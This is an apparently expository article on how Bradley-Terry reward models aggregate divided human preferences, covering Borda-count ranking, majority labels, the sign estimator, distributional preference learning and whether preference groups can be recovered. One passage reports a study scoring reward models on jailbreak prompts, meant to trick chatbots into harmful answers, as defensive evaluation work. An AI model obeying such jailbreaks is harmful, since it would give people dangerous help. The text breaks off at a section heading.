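Suppose annotators compare three replies to a customer's complaint, one formal, one friendly and one jokey. Fifty-one percent rank them formal, friendly, jokey, from best to worst, and the other 49% rank them friendly, jokey, formal. Everyone always picks the reply they rank higher, and each pair comes up equally often. The closest Bradley-Terry model scores friendly 0.71 above formal, and formal 0.80 above jokey.

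| Choice | Pooled labels | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| Formal over friendly | 51% | 33% |
| Formal over jokey | 51% | 69% |
| Friendly over jokey | 100% | 82% |

In the labels, formal is almost tied with both friendly and jokey, yet friendly always beats jokey. The model fits these results by giving formal a score roughly halfway between the other two. It therefore predicts that friendly beats formal two times out of three, even though friendly narrowly loses that comparison and more than half the annotators like formal best.

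Pukdee and colleagues also state when an exact match exists. Each option must have a positive number h such that the odds of A against B equal h(A)/h(B) for every pair that annotators compare. This is the requirement that odds multiply, applied only to the pairs in the data.

They also describe a way of collecting data that always satisfies the Luce rule, in which the winning and losing answers are drawn independently from two different distributions. Suppose a strong language model writes polite answers 80% of the time and curt ones 20% of the time, while a weak model writes 40% polite and 60% curt. A developer pairs their answers at random and always records the strong model's as the winner. Polite then beats curt in 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of comparisons and loses in 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%, so the odds are 6 to 1. Each answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability among winners to its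 probability among losers. This gives 0.69 for polite and −1.10 for curt, and the gap of 1.79 is log 6. The guarantee no longer holds if someone writes each winning answer by editing the losing one, because the winner then depends on the loser.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the projection result on two sets of choice probabilities. A Bradley-Terry model fits the first set exactly. They altered that set to make the second, which no Bradley-Terry model fits exactly but which has the same closest model. They then trained small networks on between 128 and 131,072 comparisons, and in both cases the learned scores approached those of the closest model. The predicted choice probabilities ended up off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the first set and 6.6 for the second. More comparisons would not remove most of the second error, because it comes from the model's inability to fit those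 probabilities.

### Why scores follow the Borda count

In the table of replies, the formal reply's two shares add up to 102% in both the labels and the model. The friendly reply's shares add up to 149% in both, taking its share against the formal reply as 49% in the labels and 67% in the model. The model gets individual pairs wrong but matches each reply's total, which explains the order it learns.

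*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that if every pair is equally likely to appear, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to any mixture of preferences ranks the options by their Borda counts. An option's Borda count is its average probability of being preferred to the others. Jean-Charles de Borda promoted another form of it as a voting rule in the 18th century.

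The proof starts from the condition for a minimum, that a small change in any one score leaves the loss unchanged. If we raise A's score slightly, the loss on each pair containing A changes in proportion to the predicted probability that A wins minus the actual one. At the minimum these changes cancel:

$$\sum_{C \neq A} \Big[\sigma\big(s(A)-s(C)\big) - P(A \succ C)\Big] = 0$$

So A's predicted total must equal its actual total. Now count a comparison of A with itself as half a win, which adds ½ to both totals because σ(0) = ½. The condition becomes

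$$f\big(s(A)\big) = \tfrac12 + \sum_{C \neq A} P(A \succ C), \qquad f(t) = \sum_{\text{all } C} \sigma\big(t - s(C)\big)$$

The function f is the same for every option, and it rises with t because each sigmoid does. An option with a higher score therefore has a higher total on the right, and so a higher Borda count.

The argument requires finite scores, but an option that never loses has no finite score. Siththaranjan and colleagues deal with this by adding a small penalty on large scores, and the theorem still holds.

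Parts of the result are much older. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the matching of totals back to Zermelo and notes that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. The early versions assumed the choices followed a Bradley-Terry model. The later theorem matters here because it makes no assumption about how the labels arose.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator was, the day of the week, a lapse of attention, or which of two sets of instructions the annotator was following. Training averages over all of this missing information in the same way.

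Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as rewarding wide acceptance over strong support. A reply that nobody dislikes can outrank one that most people love and the rest reject, as the friendly reply outranked the formal one. Some people want this from a voting rule, but the traditional complaint is that it favours bland options over distinctive ones.

It also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 51% who like formal best pretended to like friendly least, friendly would win only 49% of its comparisons with each of the others. The Borda counts would then be 51% for formal, 50% for jokey and 49% for friendly, so formal would come first.

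### When some pairs appear more often than others

Real datasets rarely contain every pair equally often. With uneven sampling, the condition for a minimum gains a weight for each pair:

$$\sum_{C \neq A} n(A,C)\Big[\sigma\big(s(A)-s(C)\big) - P(A \succ C)\Big] = 0$$

The model still reproduces each option's total number of wins, but over the comparisons that actually took place.

Halpern and colleagues show that the theorem still holds in one important case, when a developer draws both responses independently from the same source, such as a language model. Scores then rank responses by their probability of beating a random response from that source, so a response's rank depends on what else the language model tends to write.

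Near-duplicate answers make this a practical problem. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, so A ranks first. The language model then produces a copy of B with a typo, which everybody ranks just below B. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each version of B. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of those with its copy, for an average of 70%. B therefore moves into first place, even though nobody has changed their opinion of A or B.

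If annotators followed the Luce choice rule, B and its copy would have nearly equal weights and each would win about half of the comparisons between them, so B would stay in second place. But people can often easily tell similar options apart by small differences, as in Debreu's example of the two Beethoven recordings. Halpern and colleagues expect near-duplicates to matter more as language models get better at paraphrasing.

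When responses differ in how often they meet each opponent, their scores need not follow their average win rates. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), which proves the Borda result for leaderboards of language models, warns that it may fail when some pairs are compared more often than others. Sometimes it is better for scores to depart from win rates. Suppose A, B and C have weights 4, 3 and 0.3, and annotators compare A with B 10 times and B with C 90 times. B wins about 86% of its comparisons and A only 57%, because B mostly meets a weak opponent. A Bradley-Terry model accounts for the strength of opponents and correctly puts A above B.

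It can make this correction because the labels in that example obey the rule. When labels don't obey the rule, uneven sampling changes the scores. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two thirds of the labels. With equal sampling, all three get the same score. If annotators compare A with B ten times as often as they compare the other pairs, A scores 0.29 above C, and C scores 0.29 above B. If B and C are the frequent pair instead, B comes first, so the ranking depends on which pair the developer chooses to sample most.

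### A strong minority against a mild majority

The Borda count depends on how often people prefer an option, and hardly at all on how much. Suppose 60% of people favour A by 2 score units, and 40% favour B by 10. The first group picks A 88% of the time, and the second almost never does. If both follow the Luce choice rule, A's share of the labels is

$$0.6\,\sigma(2) + 0.4\,\sigma(-10) \approx 0.528 + 0.00002 \approx 53\%$$

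A single score therefore ranks A first, 0.11 above B. Yet the average gap across the population is

$$0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 10 = -2.8$$

so B is better on average by 2.8 units. Tuning widens the discrepancy. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that produces both equally often, the tuned model produces A about 76% of the time, whereas training on the average scores would make it produce B almost every time.

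A stronger preference in the minority can't change this. If the second group favoured B by 100 units instead of 10, A's share would fall by less than 0.002 percentage points, because the group already picks B nearly every time. A would win more than half the labels whatever the second group's gap, even though B is better on average whenever that gap exceeds 3.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a more concrete case, in which a company trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which slightly improves the experience of the majority and may leave poorer students unaware that they could afford college.

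They also give a formula that explains the difference. If each person always picks the option with the higher score, an option's Borda count is its percentile in each person's scores, averaged across people. The grant information might rise from the 40th percentile to the 99th for a poor student, but it can't gain more weight than that, however much the student needs it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores do rank options by average utility when people's deviations from that average are independent across options and follow the same distribution for every option. Groups with different tastes violate the independence condition, since somebody who dislikes one jokey reply will probably dislike the next.

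No other training method can fix the problem in general, because the information is missing from the labels. A population in which everyone favours A by 0.11 units also gives A 53% of the labels. The average gap is +0.11 in that population and −2.8 in the divided one, but a method trained only on comparisons of A and B must return the same answer for both. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this impossibility, which holds even with unlimited labels on every pair.

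Whether B is better for this population is also debatable. The calculation assumes that a score unit is worth the same to everybody, but a large gap in scores can reflect decisive choices as well as strong feelings. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Still, the example shows that a reward model's scores are not averages of what people want, and a developer who treats them as averages may get even the order of the options wrong.

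### Whether getting the order right is enough

Sun and colleagues offer a different defense of reward models. They argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, because the developer uses it to find good ones, and they call this requirement order consistency. Squaring a set of positive scores, for instance, changes the gaps between them but not their order. Sun and colleagues argue that the Bradley-Terry model meets this requirement but is not the only option, and that the developer doesn't need to solve the harder problem of predicting choice probabilities accurately.

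Their alternative is an ordinary classifier that predicts from one response alone whether it won its comparison. The classifier's log-odds serve as the score. They compared the two approaches in over 12,000 runs, using six language models, two datasets and "gold" reward models in place of annotators. In each run, a language model wrote 500 responses to a prompt, the trained reward model chose one, and the gold model evaluated the choice.

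The classifiers did better overall and held up better as the share of wrong labels rose from 5% to 38%, although Bradley-Terry models did better when it was below 10%. The classifiers had this overall advantage even though the simulated annotators followed the Luce choice rule, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

The argument assumes that each response has a single true utility. Sun and colleagues also assume that a label agrees with the true order at least half the time, and more often when the gap between the two utilities is larger. If we take the average score as the true utility in the last example's divided population, labels agree with the true order only 47% of the time, so more labels would increase the model's confidence in the wrong order.

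The classifier has the same problem. If opponents are chosen at random, the probability that a response wins is its Borda count, apart from small effects of how often it is compared with itself. So with enough data, the classifier ranks a mixed population's responses in the same order as a Bradley-Terry model does.

An order-consistent score is enough when a program picks the single best of 500 responses. But reinforcement learning with the usual penalty multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β), so the size of every gap between scores affects the result. A developer who wants a language model to keep producing two popular kinds of answer in reasonable proportions needs the right gaps, and order-consistency does not supply them.

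### One label per pair, and majority votes

Voting theorists have a stricter test, which requires a ranking method to put an option first if a majority prefers it to each of the others. Such an option is called a Condorcet winner. In the example of the three replies, the formal reply is the Condorcet winner, but the Bradley-Terry model ranks it second. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked why reinforcement learning from human feedback works so well in practice when it fails tests like this.

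They answer that developers usually pay for only one label per comparison. The share of labels favoring a response in any comparison is then 0% or 100%, and its Borda count is the fraction of its comparisons that it won. If one response beat all the others in the recorded labels, no other response can have a higher count, so it gets the highest score. If the recorded labels form a consistent ranking, the model also recovers that ranking.

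This guarantee concerns the recorded labels, which may not reflect the population. Suppose a different random annotator labels each of the three pairs of replies. Formal, the population's Condorcet winner, wins both of its comparisons and gets the highest score with probability 0.51 × 0.51, or 26%. Friendly does so with probability 49%. In the remaining 25% of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three replies get equal scores. Across many similar prompts, a network that gives similar replies similar scores would average these outcomes, which would bring the result back towards the Borda count.

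Collecting several labels per pair and keeping only the majority's choice changes the ranking rule. Xiao and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model trained on such labels ranks options by the number of rivals they beat, known as the Copeland rule. Formal beats two rivals, friendly beats one and jokey beats none, so formal now comes first. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems already use majority labels to try to remove noise.

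However, the majority has to be that of the whole population. A majority of three random annotators would prefer formal to friendly only 51.5% of the time, barely more often than a single annotator would. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs far more annotators and data.

Majority labels also discard minority preferences. Formal's 51% becomes 100%, and the loss pushes its score up without limit. For the 60/40 population, A's 53% becomes 100%, which reinforces the wrong order. In the café, lukewarm's 57% against each of the other cups would also become 100%. So majority voting can replace a compromise with the majority's favourite, or strengthen a compromise that wins its pairs, but it doesn't preserve several modes.

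Xiao and colleagues recognise this limitation. They argue that if three people prefer one response and two prefer another, a language model that produces only the first does not reflect the other two people's preference. For a divided population, they propose a target called group preference matching. They split the population into groups so that each group's choices fit a Bradley-Terry model, then average the groups' distributions in proportion to group size. This average has the same form as the density mixture, so it preserves modes.

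Ordinary training does not achieve group preference matching. For the three replies, matching would give 51% formal, 49% friendly and no jokey replies, but the fitted scores correspond to 29%, 58% and 13%. The friendly reply gets most of the probability even though it is only the second most common favourite, and the jokey reply gets some even though nobody ranks it first.

One proposal is to replace the label shares in the loss with the shares that a single person with the target distribution would produce. The target would be estimated by counting how many annotators rank each response first. Pooled pairwise labels don't contain those counts, so annotators would have to choose from, or rank, the whole set of responses.

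### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues keep pairwise labels and a single score but change the loss. They aim to rank responses by the population's average score, which Shirali and colleagues also analyse.

They first explain why the standard loss misses that average. When differences between responses follow a bell curve and each person's score is a weighted sum of a response's features, the fitted weights are proportional to an average over people in which each person counts according to

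$$P(1-P)$$

averaged over pairs, where P is that person's probability of picking the first response. This quantity is 0.25 for someone who picks at random, 0.09 for someone who picks one side 90% of the time, and about 0.01 at 99%. The standard method thus gives the most influence to people who are unsure and very little to people with firm views. Those who feel strongly enough drop out altogether.

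The sign estimator counts how many labels the scores get right, and ignores by how much. For a label y, equal to +1 if the annotator picked A and −1 if the annotator picked B, it minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(s(A) - s(B)\big)\big]$$

For any single pair, the best choice is to give the higher score to the reply that most labels favor. This ranks the three replies formal, friendly, jokey. Majority voting gives the same order, but with a single score the developer doesn't need several labels on each pair.

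Siding with the majority selects the option with the higher average score if people's deviations from the average score gap are symmetric. Suppose A's score exceeds B's by t on average. Symmetry means that for every person whose gap is t + d, there is another whose gap is t − d. If t is zero, these two people pick A with probabilities σ(d) and σ(−d), which average 50%. If t is positive, everyone is more likely to pick A than when t is zero, so A's share rises above 50%.

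The 60/40 population fails this condition because the two groups' deviations from the average gap differ in both size and frequency. The average gap is −2.8, so the larger group deviates by +4.8 and the smaller by −7.2. Most labels favour A, and both the sign estimator and the standard method rank A first. If the groups were equal in size, the average gap would be −4 and the deviations +6 and −6. A would then win 44% of the labels, and both methods would correctly rank B first.

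When two groups disagree and the members of each share the same tastes, the distribution of tastes can be symmetric only if the groups are equally large. The symmetry assumption therefore rules out the simplest case of a majority and a minority. It allows tastes that vary in a bell curve around the average, as economists often assume of consumers. Even then, the standard method can get the average wrong when there are many options, because it balances errors across pairs.

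To recover the average from a limited set of features, the method also needs pairs whose differences cover every direction, including pairs that are nearly equal. Its error shrinks slowly, with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving it takes about eight times as many labels. A count of correct labels is a step function, which has no useful gradient for ordinary training, so Aouad and colleagues replace the step with a sigmoid that they make steeper during training.

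The sign estimator was tested on 200 simulated personas whose tastes did not satisfy the symmetry assumption. The standard method disagreed with the population's average preference on about 12% of pairs, and the sign estimator on 8%. The sign estimator also reduced the angle between the learned feature weights and the true average from 63° to 41°, where 0° would be a perfect match. It outperformed an algorithm that sorted the personas into two, three or five groups, even though that algorithm used information about which labels came from the same persona.

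The personas disagreed only mildly. On average, the chance of picking a given response differed by 10 percentage points between two personas. When the researchers artificially increased the disagreement, the sign estimator's advantage grew. The paper has since appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, and Aouad and colleagues also report more accurate predictions than the standard method on real human-feedback datasets.

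Even a perfect sign estimator would not preserve modes, because the average score it estimates doesn't preserve them. Scores are logarithms of densities. If half the population has a bell curve centred on iced coffee and the other half has one of equal width centred on hot coffee, the average of the logarithms has a single peak halfway between them. Lukewarm coffee has the highest average score in this population because each half strongly dislikes the other's favourite. The sign estimator can still find a better compromise than the standard method.

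### A spread of scores for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose to show the developer where people disagree. In distributional preference learning, the reward model gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one number. In the simpler of two versions, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and the probability that A beats B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(A) - \mu(B)}{\sqrt{\tau(A)^2 + \tau(B)^2}}\right)$$

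where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. This is Thurstone's model with a separate spread for every option. The other version divides the score scale into steps and learns a probability for each step, so it can represent a response that people either love or hate.

The spread does not shrink to zero as data accumulate, because it stands for disagreement and not for a lack of labels. To measure disagreement across a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues use the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between responses:

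$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu) + \mathbb{E}[\tau^2]}$$

A value near 1 means people largely agree about which responses are better, and a low value means something other than the responses strongly affects the labels.

The first test of distributional preference learning used artificial data in which the options are numbers from 0 to 1. Everyone values an option below 0.8 at its own number. An option from 0.8 upwards is worth twice its number half the time and nothing the other half. An option at 0.9 is therefore worth 0.9 on average, more than any option below 0.8, but its Borda count is the same as that of an option at 0.4. The standard method's scores closely followed the Borda count, while distributional preference learning gave each option from 0.8 upwards a wide spread of possible scores.

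The main test used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Annotators picked the more helpful response in half of it and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers removed the record of which instruction applied and trained the bell-curve version on the labels. The r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 on the two combined. For the version with steps, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The mixture gave the lowest value in both versions, so the method detected it without information about what had been mixed.

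The r² values are hard to interpret without a comparison, though. A value of 0.53 came from the mixed data in one version and from harmlessness labels alone in the other. Careless annotators would also lower r², so a developer with only the combined data would still have to find out why the value was low.

The researchers then tested the reward model on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. For each jailbreak, they checked whether the model scored a safe response or a harmful one higher. The harmful response is often more "helpful", since the safe one refuses. They also tried a cautious rule that scores each response by the bottom 1% of its range, so that wide disagreement lowers its score.

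| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, combined labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curves, combined labels | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curves, cautious rule | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Steps, combined labels | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Steps, cautious rule | 13.4% | 66.2% |

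Both versions did slightly worse than the standard model when judged by their average scores, so the improvement came from the cautious rule and not from learning a spread by itself. In one example, the prompt asked for an encyclopedia article about tools for cutting down a stop sign. The harmful response had a higher average score than the refusal but also a wider spread, so the cautious rule ranked the refusal higher.

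Caution makes sense when one side of a disagreement concerns safety, but in a disagreement about taste it pushes the language model further towards the middle. Iced and hot coffee would both get wide spreads, because some people love each and others can't stand it, while lukewarm coffee would get a narrow one. Lukewarm coffee would therefore rank first under a rule based on the worst reactions.

The learned spreads preserve some evidence of several modes, which a single score discards. A developer can see that opinions on iced coffee are divided and look into it. But the model treats the scores of two responses as independent draws, so it cannot record that the people who like iced coffee are the ones who dislike hot. To serve each group its favourite, a developer would need to know which likes and dislikes go together, which requires a model that represents more than one annotator. *Learning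 Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) continues the work on learned spreads with a more general model, which reduces to Bradley-Terry when the difference between two scores follows a standard logistic distribution.

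## Whether separate groups can be recovered from comparisons

To serve each group its favourite, a developer has to learn which tastes exist in the population and how common they are. Many datasets contain only anonymous labels, which are comparison results with no record of who gave them. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. For some populations, the groups' tastes are not identifiable from anonymous labels.

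### Opposite tastes cancel out

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) give a short proof in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. They assume that a person's score for a response is a weighted sum of its features, such as length and formality. If θ is the list of one person's weights and Δ is the list of differences between two responses' features, then under the Luce choice rule the person picks the first response with probability σ(θ·Δ).

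Now suppose that half the population has weights θ and the other half has exactly the opposite weights, −θ. Each person compares one pair. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), the share of labels for the first response is

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(\theta\cdot\Delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-\theta\cdot\Delta) = \tfrac12$$

Every pair splits evenly, whatever θ is. The labels therefore look the same whether the two halves disagree about length or formality, whether they disagree mildly or strongly, and even if everyone picks at random.

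Unequal groups run into the same problem. Two people with opposite tastes always average to an even split, so we can replace them with two people who have no preference without changing the labels. Suppose 60% of people have weights θ and 40% have −θ. Writing z for θ·Δ,

$$0.6\,\sigma(z) + 0.4\,\sigma(-z) = 0.2\,\sigma(z) + 0.8 \times \tfrac12$$

The right-hand side describes a population in which 20% have weights θ and 80% have no preference. Anonymous pairs can therefore show at most how many more people hold each taste than hold its opposite.

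### Two groups and at least five options

The outlook is much better if the developer knows that there are exactly two groups and their tastes aren't exact opposites. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, studied two groups that each follow the Luce choice rule. The first group has weights a and makes up a share p of the population, and the second has weights b. For every pair of options i and j, unlimited labels give the percentage

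$$\eta_{ij} = p\,\frac{a_i}{a_i+a_j} + (1-p)\,\frac{b_i}{b_i+b_j}$$

The developer has to infer a, b and p from these percentages. With n options, there are n(n − 1)/2 percentages. There are 2n − 1 unknowns, because we can set one weight in each group to 1.

| Options | Percentages | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 |

In the café with three cups, a developer has three percentages and five unknowns, so many pairs of groups fit the labels equally well. There must be at least five options for the percentages to be as numerous as the unknowns.

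Even then, the equations could have several solutions because they aren't linear. Zhang and colleagues used algebraic geometry to show that, under a technical condition, counting the solutions for one example is enough. They took weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for one group, 1, 8, 9, 3 and 2 for the other, and a 30/70 split. A computer algebra program found only the true solution and its copy with the two groups' names swapped. With five options, the groups are therefore identifiable for almost all weights and shares. Each further option adds two unknowns, which the new percentages almost always determine.

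"Almost all" means here that the exceptions take up no volume in the space of possible weights and shares, just as a line takes up no area on a sheet of paper. The opposite tastes in Chidambaram and colleagues' proof are such an exception, since one group's weights fix the other's. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with two populations. In the first, half the people love options 1 and 2 and the other half dislike both. In the second, half love option 1 and dislike option 2, and the other half do the reverse. If everybody is neutral about the remaining options and the feelings are equally strong, every pair splits evenly in both populations.

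The two results are compatible, but the positive one is less useful in practice than "almost all" suggests. People's tastes aren't random points in a space of weights, and on a divisive question two groups may well be close to opposites. Near an exception to the theorem, very different populations produce almost the same percentages. The theorem also assumes that the developer knows every percentage exactly, but even 10,000 labels on an evenly split pair leave a standard error of half a percentage point. Finally, the developer needs comparisons for every pair among five responses to the same prompt, and many datasets have only one pair per prompt.

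Knowing the groups' sizes in advance doesn't guarantee that the groups can be recovered either. A theorem that holds for almost all combinations of weights and shares can still fail for a particular share, so Zhang and colleagues needed a separate proof for known shares. They completed it for a 70/30 split and expect the same procedure to work for other splits. The equal split in the café example would need its own check.

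Less is known about more than two groups. Fang and colleagues, surveying the field in September 2026, list the two-group theorem as settled and many other cases as open. Many more groups can be recovered when each person ranks all the options, because every ranking contains many comparisons by the same person. They report a 2016 result by Zhao and co-authors that covers up to 24 groups for ten fully ranked options, again with exceptions.

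### Separating the coffee drinkers

Dumoulin and colleagues separated their two coffee drinkers using anonymous labels. Their model treats the annotator's group as an unobserved variable with a fixed number of possible values. They had to supply the correct number, which they call an important drawback. They suggest that a continuous variable might avoid this, but had not tried it.

The known obstacles do not arise in the coffee data. There are two groups of unequal size, the comparisons cover a range of temperatures, and the tastes are not opposites. Both annotators would choose a cup at 2.5 over a scalding one at 10, even though only one of them likes hot coffee.

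The sentence experiment, where the same approach failed, was probably harder because the two groups were equally large and had nearly opposite tastes, and because the comparisons covered a far smaller part of the possible options.

### One choice among three options

Asking users to choose among three answers instead of two can reveal opposite tastes that cancel out in pairwise comparisons. Suppose a chatbot can give a long, medium or short answer. Half the users score them 2, 0 and −2, and the other half score them −2, 0 and 2. Every pair splits evenly, but when each user picks one answer out of all three, 44% pick long, 12% medium and 44% short. If the scores were half as far apart, medium would get 24%, and if every user were indifferent, it would get a third. Medium's share therefore shows how strongly the groups disagree.

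To see why in general, suppose option A has a small extra amount x of some feature and the other options are alike. Let θ now be a person's weight on that feature, and let 𝔼 be the average over people. The probability of picking A from a pair or from three options is then

$$P_2 = \tfrac12 + \tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}[\theta]\,x - \tfrac1{48}\,\mathbb{E}[\theta^3]\,x^3 + \dots$$

$$P_3 = \tfrac13 + \tfrac29\,\mathbb{E}[\theta]\,x + \tfrac1{27}\,\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]\,x^2 + \dots$$

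The formula for pairs contains only odd powers of θ, so opposite tastes cancel. The formula for three options also contains 𝔼[θ²], which measures how strong the tastes are regardless of their direction.

Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a theorem that the economist Jeremy Fox and co-authors proved in 2012. It shows that one choice among three or more options per person is enough to recover the whole distribution of tastes, without assuming any number of groups. The theorem has three further conditions:

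- Extreme tastes must be rare enough for the averages of θ, θ², θ³ and so on to determine the distribution. Bell curves and most other common distributions satisfy this.
- The options must vary in every feature, and some must be nearly identical.
- People's tastes must be independent of the prompts and responses they see.

The last condition is easy to break. If users write their own prompts, programmers will judge more code than novelists do, and differences between the prompts will look like differences in taste.

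The theorem also assumes that each person follows the Luce choice rule when choosing among three options, which the commuters in the red and blue bus example don't. If the commuters are all alike, each taking the train half the time and each bus a quarter of the time, an analyst who assumes the rule would wrongly infer two groups, with half the commuters strongly preferring the train and half preferring the buses. The analyst couldn't detect the mistake from these choices, because they fit that description perfectly.

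### Two labels from the same person

A developer who keeps using pairs can instead record which labels came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues show what this adds. Let Δ now be the gap between one person's scores for A and B, with average Δ̄ across the population. If the gaps don't vary too much, the share of pooled labels for A is approximately

$$\sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)$$

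where σ″ is the second derivative of the sigmoid. Standard training keeps only the first term, so it treats an average gap as if everybody had it. The second term corrects for disagreement. When A is ahead on average, σ″ is negative, and disagreement pulls A's share down towards 50%.

The correction requires the variance of the gaps, but Shirali and colleagues prove that no M-estimator can consistently recover it from anonymous labels. An M-estimator is any method that minimises an average loss over the data, as almost all ordinary training does.

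Two labels from each person are enough to get around this. If P is one person's probability of picking A, two independent answers to the same question are both "A" with probability P². Across the population, the developer can therefore estimate 𝔼[P²] as well as 𝔼[P], and

$$\mathrm{Var}(\Delta) \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}[P^2] - \mathbb{E}[P]^2}{\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2}$$

The numerator is the variance of people's choice probabilities, and the denominator converts it into score units. The developer doesn't have to ask anyone the same question twice. Shirali and colleagues train a network on pairs of different questions answered by the same person, then use it to predict the result for two identical questions.

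The formula is most accurate when disagreement is mild. If half the population has a gap of 0.5 and the other half −0.5, the true variance is 0.25 and the formula gives 0.24. With gaps of 2 and −2, the true variance is 4 and the formula gives only 2.3, because choice probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%.

In the simulation with 40 responses on a circle, the correction made DPO favour the responses with the highest average scores. Making the correction stronger than the theory suggests brought the results closer still.

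Shirali and colleagues also consider a developer who can get a label from every group on every pair. Under the Luce choice rule, the odds that all groups pick A rather than all picking B are

$$\prod_u \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = \exp\Big(\sum_u \Delta_u\Big)$$

where Δ_u is group u's gap. Pairs on which everybody agrees thus reveal the average gap exactly. But there may be few of them. If one group favours A by 2 and another favours B by 10, they agree only 12% of the time. With more than three groups, Shirali and colleagues prove that any loss that trains the language model directly and reliably finds the best model for the average score must ignore every pair with disagreement. They suggest training a separate reward model for each group, averaging the scores and relabelling the data with the average.

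In an experiment with Llama-3-8B, an ordinary reward model agreed with the three groups' average score on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained only on unanimous labels agreed on 93.9%. For DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. To get unanimous labels, the researchers redrew the three groups' answers to each pair until they agreed, and the comparison does not account for the extra labels this required.

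### Repeated questions and the option to abstain

A developer who knows exactly how often people pick A may still want to know why they disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) separates three quantities for a single pair. A pick of A counts as +1, a pick of B as −1 and no preference as 0, and m is one person's average answer.

- μ is the average of m across people, or how far the population leans towards A.
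- τ is the variance of m across people. This is the persistent disagreement, which comes from stable differences between them.
- α is the share of answers that would be "no preference" if the form allowed it.

If the form doesn't allow it, Saravanan and colleagues assume that people without a preference toss a fair coin. The share of labels for A is then (1 + μ)/2, which depends on neither τ nor α. They prove that anonymous labels leave open every combination with

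$$\alpha \le 1 - |\mu| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2$$

For example, if 70% of labels favour A, then μ is 0.4. The persistent disagreement could be anything from 0 to 0.84, and up to 60% of the answers could be coin tosses. The table shows three populations that all split evenly between A and B.

| Population | Two people disagree | One person gives different answers when asked twice | Abstains if allowed |
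|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between A and B | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two equal camps with firm views | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking people the same question twice distinguishes the firm camps from the other two populations, and letting them abstain distinguishes people who waver from people who have no preference. A developer needs both methods to tell all three populations apart.

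The persistent disagreement follows from two rates that are easy to measure. Two labels of +1 or −1 have a product of −1 if they disagree and +1 otherwise, so they disagree with probability

$$D = \frac{1 - \mathbb{E}[\text{product}]}{2}$$

If the labels come from two different people, they are independent and the average product is μ². If they come from the same person, who answers independently each time, the average product for that person is m². Across the population this averages to μ² + τ, because the average of a square is the squared average plus the variance. Therefore

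$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{1-\mu^2}{2} - \frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Disagreement between people minus disagreement within a person equals half the persistent part.

Comparing disagreement within and between annotators directly tests whether there is one annotator with two tastes or two annotators with one taste each. When the café's two annotators compare cold with lukewarm coffee, labels from different randomly drawn annotators disagree 49% of the time, while two labels from the same annotator disagree only 20% of the time. This 29-point gap gives a τ of 0.57. If everyone liked both cold and hot coffee, both rates would be 44% and τ would be zero.

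The test depends on people answering afresh the second time. If they remember and repeat their first answer, people who are wavering appear to have a firm view, and the estimate of τ comes out too high. The test also assumes that people without a preference are equally likely to choose either response. If they always pick the longer one, μ mixes real preferences with a habit, and Saravanan and colleagues note that forced choices then conceal even more.

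Saravanan and colleagues ran a simulation in which a program had to decide whether to average out the disagreement on a question, personalise the answer or ask people for more information. With 512 anonymous labels per question, it did little better than chance. It chose reliably with up to 64 repeated answers and 64 answers with the option to abstain, but it needed both kinds. Their mathematical guarantee would require far more data, about 9,000 repeats for one question in this simulation at 95% confidence. They generated all the data from their own model, so the simulation does not show how people behave.

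Repeating one question doesn't show which tastes go together. For that, a developer needs each person's answers to several different questions.

### Sorting people into groups with EM-DPO

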